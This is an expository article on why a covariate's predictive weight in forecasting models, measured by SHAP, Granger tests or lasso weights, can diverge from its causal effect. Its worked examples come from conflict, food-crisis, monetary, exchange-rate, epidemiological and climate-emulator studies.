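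Machine-learned models that simulate climate over decades have to respond to slow changes that weather models can ignore, and those responses are hard to learn from data. According to *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), the model ACE2-ERA5 reproduces the recent climate accurately, including years held out of its training data. But when researchers warm the sea surface uniformly, it predicts that the land will cool. One likely reason is that sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together in the historical record, so the record contains little information about their separate effects.

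Even a model that gives carbon dioxide the right weight in the long run can get the path of warming wrong. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test in which the carbon dioxide concentration suddenly quadruples. In a physical climate model, the oceans take a very long time to warm in response. One of the machine-learned models skipped this phase and went straight to the final, warmer state. The paper suggests that the model's training objective encouraged it to match each state to the current carbon dioxide level and neglect the delay. Such a model would be a poor guide to what an emissions cut would achieve within ten years.

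### Economic conditions and polls before an election

The horizon matters in a similar way in election forecasting. Forecasters often combine polls with "fundamentals", such as economic growth and whether the governing party has been in office for a long time. In an invented example, suppose that a forecast of the governing party's vote share from fundamentals alone has a typical error of 4 percentage points, or a variance of 16. Suppose also that polls taken on the eve of the election have a typical error of 2 points, or a variance of 4, and that random drift in public opinion adds 0.1 to this variance for each day remaining until the election.

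If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance. The weight on fundamentals *h* days before the election is then

$$w_h = \frac{4 + 0.1h}{(4 + 0.1h) + 16}$$

This gives 68% at 300 days, 47% at 100 days, 30% at 30 days and 20% on the eve of the vote.

The economy matters at least as much to voters in November as it did in January, but they have had more time to react to it, so the polls now contain more of its effect. Concluding that voters had stopped caring about the economy because the weight on fundamentals fell from 68% to 20% would be the same mistake as reading a low gate on income as evidence that poverty doesn't cause war.

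### Conflict forecasts at different lead times

The conflict studies described earlier allow only a partial comparison across horizons. DynAttn uses the same gates at every horizon, so they cannot show whether a factor's weight changes. Attinà and colleagues selected covariates separately for each lead time from two to seven months, but they fitted one country at a time, so a factor that never changes within a country could not be selected at any lead time.

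Chadefaux and Schincariol pooled about 50 countries and found that the four structural covariates added about as little to a forecast from past violence at three and six months as at one month. In the worked system, adding poverty to a year of monthly data would reduce the typical error by about 1% at one month, 3% at three months and 5% at six. A random forest could miss a gain of 1%, but a gain of 5% should be easier to detect. The absence of a larger gain at longer horizons is therefore stronger evidence against a large role for these four covariates than the one-month result.

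This evidence is still limited. The violent countries in the sample probably differ less from one another in structural conditions than countries in general do. Six months is also a short time for income or institutions to have an effect. Effects that take ten years to build up would be almost undetectable at both the one-month and six-month horizons.

Goldstone's team forecast over longer periods, and their model was almost as accurate with data from four years before onset as with data from two. Slow variables lose little predictive value over time because they hardly change. A country's infant mortality, for example, usually changes little in two years. In the worked system, by contrast, only 8% of a fluctuation in violence remains after two years, and less than 1% after four. But the model's accuracy at longer horizons shows only that its covariates persist, and a proxy can persist as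 well as a cause can.

### A proxy can gain weight in the same way

Return to the worked system and replace poverty with night-time light, which has a correlation of 0.8 with poverty (counting darkness as positive) and no effect on violence. The forecaster now knows current violence and the satellite images, but not poverty itself. The weight on darkness at horizon *h* is

$$0.59\,(1 - 0.9^h)$$

The weight on darkness rises from 0.06 at one month to 0.42 at twelve. The weight on poverty itself was $1 - 0.9^h$, so the two grow in exact proportion, by a factor of about seven over the year. Installing street lamps would leave violence unchanged, but nobody could tell that from the shape of the curve. If the forecaster also had perfect data on poverty, the weight on darkness would be zero at every horizon, but perfect data on a structural factor are rare.

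The interest rate in the US data may be partly a proxy too. A central bank sets the rate in response to its own forecasts of inflation and growth, which draw on far more information than the four series in the tests. Some of the rate's ability to forecast GDP a year ahead could come from what the bank knew when it set the rate, and the tests can't separate this from the effect of the rate itself.

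Long-range temperature forecasts have the same weakness. The price of a US postage stamp has risen along with carbon dioxide over the past century, so in a model without carbon dioxide it would also gain weight as the horizon grew. Scientists can rule out the stamp price as a cause of warming because they know how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation and can raise carbon dioxide alone in a physical model to calculate the warming.

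## Can a strong cause have no predictive value at any horizon?

Poverty, drought and carbon dioxide all gained predictive weight at long enough horizons, but a strong cause can be useless to a forecaster at every horizon. This can happen if the outcome's own history already contains the same information, if someone acts to cancel the cause's effect, if people react before the cause arrives, or if the cause is the same everywhere.

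### A long record of the outcome reveals the cause

In the worked system, poverty *s* accounts for half the variance of violence. Each country's violence fluctuates around its own value of *s*, so the average of a long record estimates *s*. Violence is so similar in neighbouring months that about 19 months carry as much information as one independent reading, and the error in the average over *n* months has a variance of about 19/*n*.

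If $V$ is the variance of *s* that remains unknown to a forecaster with this record, learning *s* exactly lowers the expected squared error by

$$(1 - 0.9^h)^2\,V$$

The factor in front of $V$ is always below 1, so the gain is smaller than $V$ at every horizon, and $V$ shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

| Length of record | $V$ | Error reduction at 12 months | Largest reduction at any horizon |
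|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.120 | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| 50 years | 0.030 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 100 years | 0.015 | 0.9% | 1.5% |

A forecaster with an infinitely long record of past violence gains nothing from knowing the poverty level, even though poverty still affects violence every month. But if poverty suddenly fell by one unit, a forecast that still relied on the old average would be too high by 0.72 twelve months later.

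In *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026) derived a general formula for this loss in linear systems. They define the causal response as a cause's squared one-step effect times its variance, divided by the variance of the noise. The Granger measure, the relative increase in forecast error from dropping the cause, equals this response times $1 - \rho^2$, where ρ is the correlation between the cause and the current outcome. For poverty, the response is 0.01/0.19 = 0.053 and ρ² is one half, so the Granger measure is 0.026. Adding more variables to the forecast can only lower it further.

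Cattafesta and colleagues also applied the formula to brain scans of ten people at rest, divided into 80 regions. The Granger measure was 39.4% below the causal response when the forecast used only the receiving region's own activity, and 73.0% below when it used all the other regions too. Their causal response comes from a fitted linear model, so it is causal only if the model includes every common influence on the regions. The percentages therefore measure how much of the modelled response the Granger measure misses because of correlation, not how far either number is from the real effect of one region on another.

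Comparing average violence across countries, instead of forecasting it, would show the effect of *s*, because each unit of poverty goes with one unit of violence. But other differences between countries would also affect the comparison. Better data would come from places where poverty changed for reasons unrelated to violence, as in a natural experiment.

### A controller cancels the effect

The economist Milton Friedman compared a central bank to a thermostat in a newspaper article, *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003). He wrote that a chart of US inflation before the mid-1980s looked like the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a variable climate, and afterward like the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat.

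The comparison has an awkward consequence for anyone who looks for causes in correlations. Let *T* be the room's temperature, *W* the effect of the weather on it, and *M* the fuel that the furnace burns, all measured from their averages. Suppose that each unit of fuel warms the room by 2°C:

$$T = W + 2M + e$$

Here *e* is a small disturbance, such as an open door, that the thermostat can't foresee. A perfect thermostat burns just enough fuel to offset the weather, so $M = -W/2$. Substituting this gives $T = e$, and therefore

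$$\text{Cov}(T, M) = \text{Cov}(e, -W/2) = 0$$

While the thermostat works, neither fuel use nor the weather is correlated with room temperature. If it keeps working and the disturbances are independent over time, today's fuel use is also uncorrelated with the temperature at any later date. Fuel still matters, because if the furnace were switched off and the weather effect had a standard deviation of 8°C, the room's temperature would vary by about that much.

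The American Prospect quotes another version from the economics blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver move the pedal up and down to keep a steady speed on a hilly road.

Imperfect control can be even more misleading. If the furnace offsets only 90% of the weather, then $T = 0.1W + e$, and the room is slightly colder on days when the furnace burns most. A regression of temperature on fuel then gives a slope of −0.22, which wrongly suggests that fuel cools the room.

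Many methods that infer causes from correlations assume Faithfulness, which roughly means that causally connected variables will also be correlated unless the structure of the causal diagram implies otherwise. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems can have correlations indistinguishable from zero between strongly connected variables, and very high ones between variables with no direct connection. The pattern survives changes in the system's parameters. Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but Kennaway objects that a control system exists to cancel disturbances. Control systems are common in biology and the social sciences, so these cancellations are not rare coincidences.

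Friedman's figures illustrate how this could happen in an economy. Velocity, the rate at which money changes hands, rose sharply in the 1990s and then fell. By Friedman's account, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and raised it to 7.5% during the fall, while inflation stayed low. Friedman put the delay between money growth and prices at about two years, but accounting for that delay wouldn't help a forecaster if the Fed had already done so. The figures alone can't confirm this account, because the Fed set an interest rate and may simply have supplied whatever money people wanted at that rate.

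To see the furnace's effect, an observer needs fuel use to vary for some reason other than the weather. Suppose the occupants sometimes turn the furnace up or down at random, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 units to fuel use. A regression on fuel alone still gives a slope of only 0.03, but adding the weather to the regression gives the true value of 2. A furnace breakdown would also help.

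### Indicators that a central bank already uses

In the 1980s, Federal Reserve officials proposed using commodity prices and other market indicators to guide monetary policy, because these indicators seemed to forecast inflation. Economists then tested the proposals by checking how much each indicator improved inflation forecasts. Woodford (1994) argued in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* that such tests can't settle which indicators a central bank should use.

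Suppose that inflation π depends on an indicator *q*, a policy setting *u* and unpredictable noise:

$$\pi_{t+1} = q_t + u_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$$

The policy that keeps inflation steadiest is $u_t = -q_t$. Inflation is then just noise, and a regression of inflation on the indicator gives a coefficient of zero. If the bank concluded that the indicator was useless and stopped watching it, the variance of inflation would rise by the variance of $q_t$. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for the indicator and 1 for the noise, the standard deviation of inflation would rise from 1 to about 2.2 percentage points.

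The equation also fits a food crisis, with *q* as the effect of drought on hunger and *u* as the effect of food aid. If a relief agency sent exactly enough aid to offset each drought, rainfall would not help forecast hunger. But if the agency stopped monitoring rainfall, it could no longer match its aid to the drought, and people would go hungry.

Although an indicator with no predictive value might suggest that the bank should keep responding to it as it does now, Woodford argues that nobody can follow this advice without knowing the bank's current rule. He adds that the best response to one indicator may change when the bank starts using others.

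High forecasting power can also mislead. Suppose the bank can't observe *q* but can read the forecast of a private economist who does. The economist publishes a forecast of α*q*, and the bank lowers inflation by λ times that forecast, so expected inflation is (1 − λα)*q*. The forecast is accurate only if α = 1 − λα, or 1/α = 1 + λ, while the bank cancels the pressure on inflation only if λ = 1/α. Both can't hold, because that would require λ = 1 + λ. If the bank fully acted on an accurate forecast, there would be no predictable inflation left to forecast, so the forecast would contain no information for the bank to act on.

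Woodford gives another example in which two indicators forecast equally well but have different effects when the bank responds to them. In a small model of an economy with a constant money supply, output and the gap between short-term and longer-term interest rates always move together. If the bank responds strongly to the gap, people's expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling, a risk that responding to output doesn't create.

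Buiter (1984), in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, also argued that a policy instrument can fail a Granger-causality test and still be able to change the outcome. Keating and Smith (2018), in *The Optimal Monetary Instrument and the (Mis)Use of Causality Tests*, compared several policy instruments in a simulated economy. One was Divisia money, an index that weights each type of money by the services it provides to its holder. It stabilised inflation better than the alternatives but was the only one that failed to Granger-cause prices. Because the economy was simulated, Keating and Smith knew which instrument worked best and could tell that the test was misleading.

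Data from real central banks are seldom this clear. The most useful data come from periods when the bank didn't respond to an indicator, or responded by more or less than usual for unrelated reasons. Woodford recommends using a structural model, one whose equations should still hold when the policy changes, and suggests testing a proposed policy in several such models because economists disagree about which one is right.

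### Markets react in advance

Nason and Rogers report in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* that few if any economic models reliably beat a random walk at forecasting exchange rates. In a random walk, every change is unpredictable, so the best forecast of the future rate is today's rate. Engel and West (2005) showed that exchange rates could behave almost like this even if fundamentals, such as the two countries' money supplies and output, determined them completely. The models' failure to beat a random walk therefore doesn't prove that fundamentals don't matter.

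Their argument starts from the fact that people who trade currencies care about future rates. Let *p* be the exchange rate and *x* the fundamentals, combined into one number:

$$p_t = (1-b)\,x_t + b\,E_t[p_{t+1}]$$

The discount factor *b*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the rate that traders expect next period. Rearranging gives the expected change:

$$E_t[p_{t+1}] - p_t = \frac{1-b}{b}\,(p_t - x_t)$$

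When *b* is close to 1, the expected change is close to zero unless the gap between the rate and the fundamentals is very large.

In a simple example, each change in *x* is half the previous change plus an unpredictable shock. The table shows the share of the variance in next period's exchange rate change that a forecaster could predict with perfect knowledge of current and past fundamentals.

| Discount factor *b* | Predictable share of the next change |
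|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.33% |
| 0.99 | 0.003% |

At *b* = 0.9, the predictable share of the exchange rate's change stays below 0.4% at every horizon, even though only fundamentals move the rate in this example. A one-unit surprise eventually raises *x* by two units. At *b* = 0.99, the rate rises by 1.98 units immediately, so almost none of the rise is left to forecast.

The theorem requires traders with rational expectations, a discount factor near 1, and fundamentals with a unit root, meaning that they have no fixed level to return to. If *x* instead followed a simple process in which part of each deviation from a fixed level fades every period, the exchange rate would be proportional to *x* and its changes would be as predictable as those of *x*, whatever the value of *b*. The theorem can also fail if the rate depends on a short-lived factor that the equation omits,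 such as a temporary premium that traders demand for holding a risky currency.

Nason and Rogers extended the result to a larger class of models of the whole economy. Kano, in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, accepts that several studies estimate a discount factor close to 1, but objects that in a standard two-country model, a value of exactly 1 implies a joint pattern of exchange rates and fundamentals that differs from the observed one.

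The theorem can't prove that fundamentals affect exchange rates, because exchange rates would be equally hard to forecast if fundamentals had no effect. Engel and West therefore tested whether exchange rates help forecast fundamentals, as they should if traders anticipate changes in fundamentals, and found some evidence that they do. A careless reader of a Granger test could conclude that exchange rates cause the fundamentals.

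The effect of fundamentals on exchange rates is easier to see in data on surprises. A researcher can compare an announced figure, such as a change in interest rates, with what traders expected just beforehand, and measure how far the exchange rate moves in the next few minutes. Food markets may behave similarly. If grain traders raise prices as soon as they expect a poor harvest, the harvest itself will add little to a price forecast that starts from current prices.

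### Everyone has the same exposure

A cause that never varies can't improve a forecast at any horizon, because it doesn't distinguish one case from another. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) gives the example of a population in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Studies comparing sick and healthy people there would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

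Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lifetime risk of lung cancer is 1% for anyone who doesn't smoke. Among smokers, it is 30% for the quarter of people who carry a certain gene and 10% for the rest. If everyone smokes, 15% of people get the disease. The gene is a useful predictor because it triples the risk, while smoking has no predictive value because everyone does it. But if nobody smoked, the rate would fall to 1% and the gene would make no difference.

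Rose also gives the real example of soft drinking water and deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Within Scotland, where all the water is soft, local death rates have no visible relation to water softness. Across the whole UK, the correlation between water hardness and the death rate is −0.67, which a study confined to Scotland could not have found. This correlation doesn't prove that soft water is harmful, since the areas with soft water differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

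Rose distinguishes the causes of individual cases from the causes of incidence, the rate of disease in a whole population. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot), a commentary on Rose's paper, shows how different the two can look even when exposure varies. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

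To find a cause that everyone shares, researchers need data from populations with different exposures, or from one population whose exposure changed over time. Marmot notes that epidemiologists distrust comparisons between populations, because in a country with more smokers and more lung cancer, the non-smokers might be the ones getting the cancer. Migrants can provide better evidence. According to Rose, they tend to acquire the disease rates of the country they move to, which makes inherited differences an unlikely explanation for most of the gap between countries.

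Marmot applies the same reasoning to famine. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines don't occur in well-functioning democracies. Studying why one starving child in a refugee camp died sooner than another might show which children to treat first, but it can't test Sen's claim, because every child in the camp lives under the same political conditions. Testing it requires comparing countries with different political systems, or the same country before and after its system changed.

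## What happens when predictive rankings are compared with causal estimates?

We knew each factor's effect in the earlier invented systems because we had written the equations. With real data, we need to compare a forecasting model's ranking of covariates with a separate estimate of each covariate's causal effect. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) produced both for food crises in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, and the two lists had little in common.

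### Forecasting food crises in 80 countries

Machefer and colleagues assembled monthly district data for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, with 83 covariates covering weather, conflict, prices, disasters, population and food consumption. They took the outcome from two systems that classify food insecurity in five phases, from minimal to famine, and a district is in crisis at phase 3 or above. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification and its West African counterpart, the Cadre Harmonisé (together IPC/CH), rely on consensus among analysts, while the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) uses scenarios written by experts.

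The team forecast crises three, six and nine months ahead. Accuracy hardly changed with lead time, so they analysed the three-month forecasts in detail. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none). Their gradient-boosting model scored 0.11 under IPC/CH, compared with 0.16 for repeating the latest assessment. Under FEWS NET, both scored 0.10.

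To rank the covariates, they trained one model for each system on data from before January 2023. They then calculated SHAP values for 74,897 later district-months in which at least one of the models forecast a crisis. They scaled the values so that an average covariate scores roughly 1, and merged the two models' values into a single ranking.

### How the causal estimates work

Machefer and colleagues then estimated how much a shock raises the probability of a crisis three months later. They counted a month as a shock if a covariate was at least one standard deviation worse than the district's own average, for example because rainfall was low or prices were high.

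Comparing months with and without a shock would be misleading if something else affected both the shock and the crisis. For example, drought might make both fighting and food crises more likely.

| | Dry months | Normal months |
|---|---|---|
| Months with fighting | 400 | 100 |
| Months without fighting | 600 | 900 |
| Crisis rate with fighting | 45% | 15% |
| Crisis rate without fighting | 40% | 10% |

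Fighting raises the crisis rate by 5 percentage points in both dry and non-dry months. But the overall crisis rate is 17 points higher with fighting (39%) than without it (22%), because most of the fighting happens in dry months, when crises are more common.

The estimator that the team used, augmented inverse-propensity weighting, corrects for this in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of a shock, *e*(*X*), from the confounders *X*. In the example it is 40% in dry months and 10% in normal ones.
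2. Fit a model of the outcome and predict each month's crisis probability twice, once with a shock ($\mu_1$) and once without ($\mu_0$).
3. Average the difference between the two predictions over all months.
4. Correct this average using the outcome model's errors. Each error is divided by the probability of what happened that month (a shock or no shock), so that unusual cases count for more.

With *D* = 1 for a month with a shock, *D* = 0 for one without, and *Y* for the outcome, the estimate is

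$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mu_1(X_i) - \mu_0(X_i) + \frac{D_i\,(Y_i - \mu_1(X_i))}{e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-D_i)\,(Y_i - \mu_0(X_i))}{1 - e(X_i)}\right]$$

If the outcome model ignores drought and predicts a crisis rate of 39% with fighting and 22% without it in every month, Step 3 gives the misleading 17 points. Correcting for the errors in months with fighting lowers this by 9 points, and correcting for those in months without fighting lowers it by another 3, which leaves the true effect of 5. If the outcome model were right and the shock probabilities wrong, the errors would average out to zero and the answer would still be 5. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. Neither model can correct for a confounder missing from the data.

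The team chose the confounders for each covariate from a causal diagram. They adjusted for weather when estimating the effect of conflict, and for conflict, weather and GDP when estimating the effect of prices. They did not adjust for conflict when estimating the effects of weather, because drought may cause hunger through conflict. All the estimates include fixed effects for country, year and calendar month.

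The method needs comparable months with and without a shock. If the probability of a shock is close to 0 or 1, the division in step 4 gives a few months very large weight. Machefer and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 5% and 95%. If at least 95% of the district-months fell outside these limits, they reported the effect as non-identifiable.

### The two lists side by side

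The table shows 11 of the 20 covariates for which the team published SHAP scores. Effects are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Covariate | SHAP score | Effect of a shock, IPC/CH | Effect of a shock, FEWS NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-price level | 2.71 | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) | not identified |
| National risk index (INFORM) | 2.05 | not identified | not identified |
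| Rainfall deficit | 1.63 | 1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) | 0.6 (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| GDP growth | 1.39 | not identified | not identified |
| Number of people displaced by conflict | 0.88 | not identified | not identified |
| Unusual temperature | 0.73 | 1.4 (0.3 to 2.5) | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.5) |
| Food-price spike | 0.59 | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.8) | 0.3 (−0.4 to 0.9) |
| Soil-moisture deficit | 0.41 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.2) |
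| Conflict events (ACLED data) | 0.35 | 1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Drought events | 0.24 | 2.4 (−0.1 to 4.8) | 4.6 (3.2 to 6.0) |
| Conflict events (UCDP data) | 0.16 | 4.9 (3.1 to 6.8) | 3.4 (2.3 to 4.7) |

The food-price level is the best predictor but has no detectable effect. Conflict events in the UCDP data have the lowest predictive score of the 20 covariates but the largest effect under IPC/CH. Events in ACLED, a separate conflict database, have the fourth-lowest score and also raise the probability of a crisis. The effects of conflict appear under both classification systems.

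The estimate for the food-price level is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Its interval extends to 1.4 points, so the true effect could be larger than the 1.0 points estimated for a price spike. The estimate also relies on few comparable months, since 89% of the shock probabilities fell outside the limits. Under FEWS NET, that share was 97%, and the effect counts as non-identifiable.

Machefer and colleagues describe weather and vegetation as the only group of covariates in which the main predictor also has an effect. This holds for rainfall under IPC/CH but not under FEWS NET, where the interval includes zero. Even under IPC/CH, 68% of the shock probabilities for rainfall were outside the limits, compared with 19% for ACLED events. Temperature and soil moisture had effects under both systems, but neither is among the best predictors. The weather effects appeared only for severe shocks.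 When the team treated the covariates as continuous, they found no significant effect per standard deviation.

The predictive model and the causal estimate may also use rainfall differently. The forecast risk rises when annual rainfall averages less than about 35 millimetres per ten days. This fixed threshold separates dry places from wet ones as well as dry years from wet ones, while the causal estimate compares each district with its own average.

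The team reported E-values to judge how easily a hidden confounder could produce these results. An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the shock and the crisis to explain away the whole estimate. For UCDP events under IPC/CH it is 1.42, so a confounder that made both fighting and a food crisis 1.42 times as likely could account for the 4.9 points. A collapsing local government could plausibly do that. For effects with intervals above zero, the E-values were about 1.2 to 1.4 under IPC/CH and 1.5 to 2.0 under FEWS NET, so the evidence for these effects is only moderately strong.

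### Why slow factors rank high here and low in DynAttn

The national risk index ranks second and GDP growth fourth in the food-crisis models, whereas DynAttn, the conflict model, gives population and economic activity almost no weight. Differences in model design could produce this contrast even if slow-changing factors were equally important causes of hunger and war.

DynAttn has a separate model for each country or grid cell, so it can use a covariate only to forecast changes over time. The food-crisis models pool many countries, and a covariate that distinguishes Haiti from Senegal can greatly reduce their error even if it stays constant over time in each country.

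The outcome's history is also much less complete than in DynAttn, which has a death count for every month. The food-security classifications are missing for 81% of district-months under FEWS NET and 87% under IPC/CH. In the data with gaps, adding the latest assessment improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points on any measure. The other covariates, including the slow-changing ones, seem to contain most of the same information.

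Conflict events probably rank low partly because they are rare. Suppose that fighting occurs in 5% of district-months and raises the forecast probability by 5 percentage points. Its mean absolute SHAP value across all forecasts is then about 0.5 points. A price covariate that moves every forecast up or down by 1 point would have twice the score, although fighting matters far more to the districts where it happens. In Palestine, the SHAP values for conflict covariates rose by 79% in one month, October 2023.

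### Non-identifiable effects are not zero effects

Machefer and colleagues conclude that food crises are "driven less by the structural baselines" than by sudden shocks. Their estimates can't support this comparison because they don't cover the national risk index, GDP growth or the number of displaced people.

The risk index has one value per country per year, so in a given year either every district in a country has a shock or none does. A model that includes country and year can therefore predict the shock almost perfectly, and all the estimated probabilities were outside the limits. GDP growth failed the same test even though it can change sharply from year to year, so the problem is partly that the data are national and annual. Fixed effects also remove most of the variation in factors that change slowly, as the next section explains.

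Other figures in the study suggest that lasting differences between countries matter a great deal. In the IPC/CH test data, 99.6% of district-months in Haiti were in crisis, compared with 2.1% in Senegal. The study defines shocks relative to each district's own average, so they should be about as common in Senegal as in Haiti. Even the largest estimated effect, 4.9 points, is far smaller than the gap of more than 97 points between the two countries. Poverty, institutions, long-running violence or differences in which districts analysts choose to assess could account for the gap. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

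The team also makes the narrower claim that a high SHAP score shouldn't decide where to intervene over the next three months. This is much easier to defend, since no aid agency can rebuild a country's institutions in that time. But an agency can't stop a war or bring rain either. To decide where to send food or cash, it would need estimates of their effects, which these data do not provide.

### A covariate can rank high without being a cause

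An index of coping strategies, such as skipping meals or borrowing food, has the fifth-highest SHAP score in the food-crisis models. Households do these things because they are already short of food. Machefer and colleagues left the index out of the causal analysis because it measures a symptom of food shortage.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so the true causal effects were known. They trained a gradient-boosting model on eight covariates. The discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs each customer had reported received the three highest SHAP scores.

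| Covariate | Relationship in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Small increase |
| Advertising spending | Raises renewal | None |
| Bugs reported | Raises renewal | None |

Customers who need the product more use it more, so they report more bugs, and they are also more likely to renew. Need is an unmeasured confounder that makes bug reports predict renewal, even though encountering a bug makes renewal slightly less likely. The discount's association with renewal has the wrong sign because sales staff offer the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested.

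Advertising spending ranks high even though the data include all its confounders. The company advertises more to customers who use the product heavily or recently received an upgrade, and heavy use and upgrades both raise renewal. Regularisation favours simple models, so the model uses advertising spending as a summary of these two real causes. In the conflict models, night-time light could stand in for several aspects of development in the same way.

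The model also understated the effect of sales calls. Calls lead to other interactions with the customer, which the model included as a separate covariate, so it attributed part of the calls' effect to those interactions. It estimated the effect of the regional economy correctly because the economy was unrelated to the other covariates and to need.

Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning. This method predicts both the covariate and the outcome from the confounders, then checks whether the unpredicted parts are related. It correctly found no evidence that advertising spending affects renewal (p = 0.85), but it estimated a large negative effect of discounts because it could not adjust for need. For such cases, they recommend finding or creating randomisation, for example by giving discounts at random.

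García-García and colleagues describe the same problem in public policy. A model may learn that places with more police have more crime, because governments send police where crime is high. Cutting police based on that forecast could increase crime.

### Changing a model's input is not changing the world

Some versions of SHAP are labeled "interventional", which can make them sound causal. The label refers to how they calculate $V(S)$, the expected prediction when only the covariates in the set *S* are known. Conditional SHAP averages over the values that the other covariates usually take given the known values in *S*. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, ignores this dependence and draws the other covariates' values from their overall distribution.

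Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a small example to argue for the interventional version of SHAP. Two covariates are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first one. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP splits this equally, giving the second covariate 0.25 although the model never uses it. Interventional SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to the first covariate and zero to the second.

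Janzing and colleagues treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, because changing an input changes the forecast however the real quantities are related. Their argument applies only to the model's calculation, and they state that in the real world the outcome may even cause the covariates.

In the subscription example, interventional SHAP would correctly show that entering more bug reports into the model raises the renewal forecast. Machefer and colleagues also used this version, so their scores describe how the forecasts respond to the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it uses, since the two versions can differ widely when covariates are correlated.

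### Adding causal assumptions to SHAP

Causal Shapley values take the relationships between the real covariates into account. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the expected prediction as

$$V(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

where *f* is the forecasting model. Setting one covariate can now change the others that it causes. The method can therefore separate a covariate's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other covariates.

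Suppose a lasso has dropped poverty from the one-month forecast in the worked system, leaving a weight of 0.95 on current violence. A country has both poverty and violence one unit above average, so its forecast is 0.95 above average. Interventional SHAP attributes all 0.95 to violence. If we assume that poverty causes violence, causal Shapley values attribute 0.475 to each, because raising poverty by one unit eventually raises violence by one unit. If we assume instead that violence causes poverty, they attribute none of it to poverty, even though the data and the forecasting model are the same.

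To compute causal Shapley values, an analyst has to supply a causal ordering of the covariates. For covariates at the same level of the ordering, the analyst must also say whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. In a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, Heskes and colleagues assumed that season affects the weather. The model made similar forecasts for a day in October and a day in December, both at about 13°C. Ordinary SHAP explained the two forecasts in the same way, while causal Shapley values reflected that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

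Causal Shapley values still describe the forecasting model, so they can repeat its misleading relationships. Martin and Haufe (2026) show this in *cc-Shapley* with a test for diabetes. Diabetes raises blood glucose, but so does a high-carbohydrate breakfast. In their formula, a glucose reading of 125 indicates about a 96% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, but less than 0.01% after one with 100 grams. For the same glucose reading, a good predictive model therefore predicts a lower chance of diabetes after a larger breakfast, although breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

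Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Once we know its value, the two become correlated even if they were independent before. Martin and Haufe remove this bias by setting the other covariates with the *do* operator instead of observing them, and breakfast then gets a score of zero. But their method assumes that the causal diagram is known and has no hidden confounders. Glucose also keeps a high score, although it is an effect of diabetes, so a high corrected score does not show that a variable is a cause.

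### Putting causal estimates into the forecasting model

Other researchers have tried to build causal estimates into the forecasting model. Hagan, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Importance for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, first estimate how strongly each covariate influences the outcome from the flow of information between time series, then train a neural network with a penalty that pulls its input weights towards these estimates. In a test with four ecological and hydrological variables, the network's use of the inputs closely matched the causal ranking, and its forecasts remained competitive.

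The penalty was designed to produce this match, so the match doesn't confirm the causal ranking. The result is only as reliable as the information-flow estimates, which come from the observed series and can be wrong if an important variable is missing. Competitive forecasts add little support, since very different weights can predict equally well.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a causal diagram from the data and uses it to adjust a pretrained model for tabular data, without retraining it. On simulated data in which the relationships changed between training and testing, the adjustment raised the AUC by 0.011 on average, while a random diagram gave no improvement. The gain grew as the method received more of the true diagram.

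Their diagram can allow for hidden confounders, but learning it requires the Faithfulness assumption, which can fail when a control system or a policy cancels an effect. The results also depend on how the data are combined. After pooling two groups of hospital patients with spinal cord injuries, Li and colleagues identified age and the blood measures albumin and haemoglobin as causes of how long patients stayed in hospital. These links had almost disappeared from each group's full diagram once the other variables were included, and the method restored them. We would expect this if the three act through the other variables, but a proxy could produce the same pattern.

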